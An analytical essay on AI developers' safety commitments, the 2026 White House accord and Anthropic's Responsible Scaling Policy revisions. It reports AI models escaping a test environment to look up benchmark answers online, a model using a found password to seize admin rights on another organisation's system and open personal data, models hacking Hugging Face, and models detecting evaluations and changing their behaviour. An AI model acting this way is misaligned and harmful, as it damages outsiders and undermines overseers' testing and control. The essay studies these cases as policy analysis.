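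Removing the data makes more sense for an open model than training it to refuse. British and American government tests, published by the US standards agency NIST, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Anyone with the weights can also train away refusals, but restoring missing knowledge is harder. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) found that small models trained without dangerous biology texts still lacked that knowledge after deliberate retraining on 300 million words and word fragments, and that leaving the texts out did not harm unrelated skills. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to remove than biology because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which would explain why K3.1 Pro kept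 most of its hacking ability.

Moonshot may have lost few customers through this sacrifice. Security firms that want to find flaws in their own software are worse off, but most buyers want a model that writes programs. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 percent.

Moonshot also had reasons to look responsible. K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. A week before the release, China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot must have planned the training before the proposal, though it may have expected the rules. The threat of regulation would explain the decision as well as conscience does, but direct profit is a poor explanation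 because Moonshot would have borne almost none of the losses from the attacks it made harder.

### Harm to strangers and shared risks

Developers can also harm strangers without a criminal being involved. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic could trace and disclose these incidents, so it bears some of the harm through embarrassment and possible claims, but it would bear less if the systems' owners never found out.

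For some risks, tracing harm to its source doesn't help because no single company is responsible. Anthropic warned, for example, that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that harm society. If five developers contribute equally to that, each can reasonably say that stopping alone would achieve little. The same reasoning applies to the speed of development. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. In his reading, Anthropic would unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

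A company's legal form can loosen this constraint. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives managers a legal justification for spending money to prevent harms that fall mostly on people outside the company, but doesn't require them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so the outsiders it is partly meant to protect can't.

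Five weeks after the filing, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Delaying sales costs the company money, and much of the protection goes to people who will never pay Anthropic. But pausing general release costs less than pausing development, because a developer can keep using the new models for its own research.

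## Have AI companies kept their pledges to governments?

Anthropic decided on that pause on its own and can end it whenever it likes. But the leading developers have also made the US government promises that outsiders can check. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

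The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments. Breaking them carried no penalty, and the government created no way to monitor them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 narrower promises, each quoted from the original text, and gave a company one point for each promise that its public documents showed it had kept.

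| Commitment | What the companies promised | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack models to look for dangers, such as help with weapons | 3 |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks | 4 |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 |
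| Provenance | Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 7 |
| Research on societal risks | Support safety teams and research, protect privacy and children | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change, and teach people about AI | 3 |

The July version of the commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read strictly, it required very little of a company that stayed behind the leaders. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one. Other promises were too vague to break. For example, companies agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams without specifying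 what powers the teams would have.

### Half marks on average

The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent). On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Apple. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50 percent. This commitment is worth three points, so leaving it out would raise the overall average only to about 57 percent.

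The total also mixes promises of very different importance. A company could earn as many points for supporting climate research, education and public understanding of AI as for protecting its model weights. Supporting those causes is good publicity, and the company might have done it anyway. Two companies with the same total can therefore differ greatly in how well they protect the public.

### What public documents can and cannot show

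Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published about themselves, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company therefore got a point for describing a practice publicly, but nobody checked whether the practice worked or even existed. If the researchers found no adequate description, they gave a zero, so a company with a zero may have broken its promise or kept it quietly.

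A score of zero is least informative for weight security. A developer has a strong commercial reason to protect its newest model from competitors, and a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may stay silent for this reason. They also point out that the commitment was a poor fit for some signers, because several largely didn't develop models. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models, though it still had to protect them before release. But five companies published something, and a company reveals little by saying that it has a programme for detecting disloyal staff. So although the 17 percent score is good evidence of secrecy, it does little to show that security was bad.

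Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments in which the companies promised to publish anything. If a company released a model covered by the commitment and published no safety tests, it broke the commitment. The seven points for public reporting therefore measure compliance more closely than the rest of the score does.

High scores don't show that the commitments changed anything either. The researchers searched back to the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for work done before it signed. OpenAI had described outside experts' tests of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before its pledge. The EPA's figures for 33/50 had the same problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did to meet it. They hope this would make it clearer what a company did because of the pledge.

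### Did earlier signers do better?

Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The six highest-scoring companies, each with at least 60 percent, all signed in July 2023. Early joiners of the Climate Challenge also did better than late ones.

The date of signing is probably not the reason, however. The same six companies make up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, which presumably helped them earn some of the four points for information sharing. They also build the most advanced models, which the commitments were about. Palantir and Salesforce mainly sell software to other organisations, so much of the list fitted them poorly. The first signers also had more time to meet the commitments, with 17 months before the researchers stopped counting, compared with five for Apple.

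Inflection was the only July signer outside the top six. Its chief executive and most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024, which probably explains its ranking better than its attitude to the pledge does.

### The accord of September 2026

Six companies made new promises on 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models had got into other organisations' computer systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the accord applies to today's most advanced models, not just to future systems. xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had, but they are not among the six.

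Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
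- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but promised to follow them regardless. The accord is not legally binding and sets no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

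The accord mostly sets out who inside and around a company should oversee it, while the 2023 commitments mostly covered what the company should do, such as testing a model or publishing the results. The accord is therefore more precise on oversight than the 2023 text, which included no outside auditor and no role for the board. But none of its four layers includes the 2023 promise to publish safety results.

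### What the December deadlines leave open

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some. A report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding, and the deadlines didn't change that. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do. It names SpaceX where the September reports name xAI, and Elon Musk runs both.

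| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor will examine, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must work |
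| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

The order of these steps is odd. A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards for the auditor to check it against. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work. And because the audits have no deadline, the board committees could review compliance in January relying only on what the company's own staff tell them.

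The deadlines are still an improvement on 2023, because from 1 January a journalist can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. Until then, nobody can say whether the six companies have kept this pledge. Meeting the deadlines would show only that they have set up the structure, which is the easiest part to adopt without changing anything else.

### Would the audits find anything?

The older programmes raise four questions about the accord, and the first is who chooses and pays the auditor. Under the accord the company does both, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment that made auditors more honest. AI auditors may be more tempted to please their clients, because a firm that specialises in auditing frontier developers has only a handful of possible customers. A Gujarat auditor who lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others.

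Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A company could also agree on a narrow scope with its auditor, get a favourable report and let customers take it as approval of the whole model. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter rules for auditors might well bring it business, but the Gujarat results support the point about independence and suggest going further. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, but disclosure wouldn't end their dependence on the client. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

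The board committee offers some protection, because managers can't easily suppress a report that goes straight to independent directors. The protection varies by company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who cause trouble.

The auditors will mainly assess whether a company's controls work, by standards that the company largely sets for itself. Responsible Care's certifiers also examined management systems, and researchers found no discernible effect on emissions. The accord's one provision about harm itself is that models should not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An auditor could count such incidents and compare them from year to year. Outsiders would learn more from that count than from a finding that the company has a suitable process, provided the company looks for incidents and records what it finds.

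The companies have agreed to announce their roadmaps, but the auditors report confidentially to the board. Confidential findings can still have an effect if other companies see them, as they do at the nuclear industry's institute. The AI companies could do something similar by comparing audit results at their regular meetings, though they have less reason to than nuclear operators, who share the cost of accidents.

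A company that breaks its pledges faces no penalty under the accord, but it could still be held liable in court. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action against OpenAI in California after its models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the models acted autonomously. The accord might also create some legal risk. If a company publicly claimed to have an independent auditor when it didn't, consumer-protection officials could treat the claim as deceptive. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse, and left out the Federal Trade Commission. But news came within weeks that the commission had subpoenaed two of the six signers.

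### Speed against enforcement

The best argument for the accord is that companies signed it while Congress was at an impasse. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought technological advances had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures also let companies try different methods and use the same ones in countries with different laws. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

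This argument is persuasive for the technical details, since a law that prescribed particular tests in 2024 might have missed models that break into websites on their own. It is much less persuasive for what the accord leaves out, because a duty to publish the auditor's findings or a fine for hiding an incident wouldn't go out of date when the models improved.

Trump also argued that the models' complexity would make them very hard for outsiders to examine. If so, this counts against the accord as well, because the third layer depends on outsiders examining the company's controls.

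The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. Some staff evidently saw the danger but could not get the company to act. A monitoring team that reports to independent directors could at least take such concerns to them. The directors might not have delayed a product, however, and nothing in the accord obliges them to do so.

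Critics want the company to pay for the harm. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, since the American public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. In the earlier model, liability would raise the private share of harm, which the accord leaves unchanged. But a court can't collect more than a company has or trace every attack to its source. An effective audit could help in those cases by finding the danger before anyone gets hurt. Liability and audits work better together than either does alone, so Pascal's claim that only his measures would reduce the risks is too strong.

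Supporters disagree about what the accord is for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called it "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated it as an accomplishment. Zuckerberg also told reporters it was a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, uses the accord's other name and calls it a positive step in many ways, but says it leaves questions unanswered. The accord's gaps matter a great deal if it takes the place of a law, but less if Amodei and Zuckerberg are right, because someone will then fill them. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments give some reason to worry, since modest voluntary programmes reduced people's interest in stricter rules.

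The timing suggests that the companies respond to the prospect of a law. In September, when Trump was opposing legislation, they signed a pledge without dates. The November elections made a federal law more likely, and a month later the companies accepted deadlines. This fits the bargaining model of regulatory threats, though the government might have asked for dates around then anyway.

### The Dumfries House Principles

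Some of the same companies helped to write a much looser document. In September 2026, King Charles invited leading figures from the industry to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could agree on principles for AI. The Ditchley Foundation then ran further confidential discussions to develop the text, which was published on 4 December (Ditchley Foundation, 2026, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*). It contains ten principles (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

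Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took part in setting out principles for human-centred AI. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. The principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

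It would be hard to score a company on principles like these, because a developer and its critics could both believe in sharing the benefits of AI fairly but disagree about whether the developer does so. The White House accord is easier to check, since a company that has no auditor in January will have missed a deadline.

Still, Canada's Responsible Care programme also began as a page of good intentions, and it took 15 years to add compulsory inspections.

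## Do AI companies' own safety frameworks hold when they become costly?

A safety framework should specify what a developer will do if its own tests suggest that a new model could help someone build a weapon, which principles about sharing the benefits of AI don't cover. The developer should decide this before it has a finished product and a launch date to protect. A framework also lets outsiders compare the company's promise with its later conduct and with later versions of the promise.

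### How a test result becomes a decision

Most frameworks consist of promises to add certain safeguards before going further if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it becomes markedly more dangerous. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, one threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that crossed it needed "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections, designed to resist persistent attempts at misuse and to stop attackers other than governments from stealing the model's weights.

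Under that version, Anthropic worked through four steps:

1. Staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested fully. It was if its effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, or if six months of smaller improvements had built up.
2. If so, they tested it fully. Unless they could show that it was well below a threshold, they had to treat it as if it had crossed.
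3. They added the safeguards for that threshold and checked that these worked.
4. They made sure that the model didn't need the next level of safeguards too, and then released it.

The second step matters most because tests for dangerous abilities rarely give a clear answer, and this step puts the burden of proof on the company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adds that recent models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, which makes a reassuring result even less reliable.

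Since February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the safety policy, have made the final decision on whether a model is too dangerous to release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's sales.

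OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the same pattern but use different terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needs them during development. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions with advice from an internal group. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

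### From one policy to an international promise

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

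Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for missing the deadline. By late 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. Some disagreed with outsiders about what they had promised. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

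### Safeguards that the frameworks added

Safety frameworks have changed how companies released some models. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan users' prompts and the model's answers and block material about weapons. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, without definitive evidence that it was, and added similar protections. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind took extra precautions with a version of Gemini 2.5.

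The classifiers mainly protect strangers, so a company seeking only profit would have had little reason to pay for them. Earlier that year, Anthropic's researchers had reported that an experimental version increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24 percent, though it raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic (2026) says its framework pushed it to develop these safeguards. This is the company's own account, and it might have built them anyway. But a deadline set in advance could plausibly lead a busy company to finish work that brings in no revenue.

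Anthropic also made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet just before it had to meet it. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights, from the attackers the standard had to stop. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a government. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the weapons threshold concerned dangers from many people having access to a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. This argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

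### Exits for when a rival goes first

Even the early promises had exceptions. From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the danger. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted them too.

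OpenAI added the best-known exception in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It argued that such a release would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

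The argument is strongest when the two models are close substitutes, because a criminal who can already download a dangerous model gains little from a second one. The argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is more capable, easier to use or much more popular. If one careless company lets a second relax its safeguards, and the second lets a third do the same, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. OpenAI's last condition slows this process but doesn't stop it, because a company that stays slightly safer than a reckless rival may still not be very safe.

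### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy covered training as well as release. Its safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to a passage of the policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, likewise describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

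On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped this commitment.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever rivals do | Carry out its own plans, and recommend stricter measures to the whole industry |
| When it must delay | Whenever its safeguards are not ready | Only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
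| Future safeguards | Required standards for each threshold | Public goals, which it may change |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists the steps the company thinks every leading developer should take, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It calls the goals in the company's new safety roadmap "not hard commitments."

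Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In the accompanying post, Anthropic also said that tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed thresholds, which made it harder to persuade anyone else to act. It added that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, has said that a security standard able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves]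 to the mast."

The collective-action problem is real, and Anthropic was more honest about it than it might have been. It could have kept the promise on paper by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it acknowledged that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Still, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause alone, "has not yet arisen," so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. Anthropic kept the commitment while the required safeguards were, by its own account, manageable at ASL-3, and withdrew it when those for later levels might not be.

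The two remaining situations in which Anthropic must delay follow the same logic. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, so a delay would do it little commercial harm. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the danger of catastrophe and Anthropic can't yet do the same, which would leave Anthropic behind the industry on safety. The policy doesn't require a delay when several developers are equally advanced and some are careless, which is when a delay would do Anthropic the most commercial harm and may be most needed.

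Since April 2026 Anthropic has made clear that it may pause even when its policy doesn't require it, and by July it was saying that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic was always free to pause voluntarily, so these statements express an intent but create no duty. Its pause in general releases on 30 November suggests that the intent was sincere.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that after the change, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that developers' safety promises were worthless. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. The new policy also does not fit easily with the promise in Seoul, which made no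 exception for cases where rivals are careless.

### Thresholds that move as models approach them

A company can also escape a promise by changing the point at which it applies. Anthropic's older policy set a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

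Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one. To cross it, a model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company explained that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize."

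That may well be true, and the older threshold may have been a poor measure of danger. But each change in 2026 made it harder for a powerful model to count as having crossed the threshold. This affects when Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report. A review is required only if the report covers a model over the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

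Something similar happened after the policy's first year, when Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some standard techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and had not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin it had promised. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could yet estimate it reliably. Few companies would have disclosed such small failures. But a company can make itself look compliant by relaxing the rules it has missed.

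Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and not all of the revisions loosened it. A version from April 2026 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company says it should avoid reviewers whose income comes entirely from AI companies. These rules are better than the ones Gujarat had for its auditors before the experiment. However, the annual outside check on whether Anthropic follows the policy covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," as did the certificates that made no measurable difference to chemical emissions.

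### A statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and public support. It also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

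*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they rarely agree about AI. Safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible. This range of signatories shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's image, but most signatories, including several eminent mathematicians, have no inside knowledge of how the company works.

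The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, as the versions above show, and the statement's organisers cite the February rewrite. The word "quietly" is unfair to that rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained on the day it took effect. It better describes the change in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the security standard in a footnote and recorded this in its changelog. The statement singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company," although OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar exceptions in their frameworks.

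Anthropic has defended itself in general terms. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company wanted a "race to the top on safety," to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially and make its rivals compete on safety. *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei had given the same answer in October, when a campaigner asked why anyone should trust the company.

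The history of the frameworks partly supports this defence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months of Anthropic's, and some companies copied its weapons classifiers. But companies also copied the exceptions that let them relax safeguards when a rival is careless. Competitors will copy a costly safeguard while the leader keeps it, and they have an excuse to drop it if the leader does.

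### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, is one of several outside groups that have graded the companies. A panel of experts uses public documents and companies' answers to a survey to give each company a letter grade in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In December 2025 the index covered eight companies and 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible plans for managing long-term risks.

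In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed, with Mistral last. Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own controls. The objection is fair for customers who want controls, but a criminal who downloads the model will not add them.

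The institute's grades measure documents and stated practices more than results, and its panel has to judge how much each one matters. The institute is also not neutral. Its founder, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic a year after the index gave the company the joint highest grade. The two positions are compatible because a ranking compares companies with each other and reveals little about whether any of them is safe enough.

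In 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or say what level of capability would make them stop development. The element that Anthropic dropped in 2026 was therefore already missing or vague in almost all of the frameworks.

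Rost's assessment compares six ways of governing AI, including American regulation of medical devices and the voluntary commitments of leading developers. One analyst rated each on six qualities, such as accountability, using a four-point scale. Rost describes the voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design in the sample, but warns that another analyst might reach different ratings. Under the paper's definition, accountability requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Anthropic's risk reports help outsiders see what the company does and partly help them make it justify itself, but its policy contains nothing on letting them impose consequences.

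### Why a promise needs a penalty

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modeled a race to study when safety promises help. Two developers compete for a large prize. A careful developer pays for safety precautions and moves at speed 1. One that skips them moves at a higher speed, s, but risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

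The figures below are each developer's average gain per round under the paper's main settings, where cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer cuts corners | 76 | 38.5 |

A developer gains more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. So both cut corners and get 38.5 each, although they would have got 51 each if both had been careful.

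This trap doesn't arise at every level of risk. When the prize is much larger than any other income, two careful developers do better than two careless ones if

chance of disaster > 1 − 1/s

But developers who copy whatever has worked for others settle on being careful only if

chance of disaster > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, the trap covers risks between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers stay careful without outside help because they fear disaster.

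Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be careful. The promise counts only if both agree, and if one breaks it, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. In their example, the penalty cuts the promise-breaker's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a careful developer. A developer that never promised faces no penalty. The researchers find that such commitments improve safety in the trap more than punishment alone, without discouraging fast development where the risk is low.

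The model supports part of Anthropic's reasoning. Its successful developers are careful only when their rivals have also committed, much as Anthropic now promises to delay if its competitors have strong safeguards. But in the model, both sides can see a breach, and the developer responsible is penalized. In the table, a developer gains about 25 by breaking its promise. To deter this, the penalty would have to be at least that large, which is half of an honest developer's payoff. No AI framework includes a penalty like this, and neither does the September 2026 accord.

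Several assumptions limit how well the model applies to real companies. It describes a short race between pairs of developers who are drawn from a large population and learn by imitation, whereas the few leading companies watch each other closely and plan ahead. More seriously, a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it. Because the model leaves out people outside the race, cutting corners is the better outcome for everyone in it even at a 30 percent chance of disaster. Including harm to outsiders would make being careful worthwhile at much lower risks, which would widen the range of risks where developers cut corners even though being careful would be better overall.

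### What the law makes binding

Governments have begun to introduce the missing penalty. Four sets of rules require, or will soon require, the largest developers to have a safety framework, but all four let the companies write most of it.

| Rules | What becomes binding | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assessing and reducing severe risks, securing models, reporting serious incidents | Whether to sign the code, and which levels of risk are acceptable |
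| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publishing a framework and following it, reporting critical incidents within 15 days, protecting whistleblowers | The thresholds, tests and safeguards |
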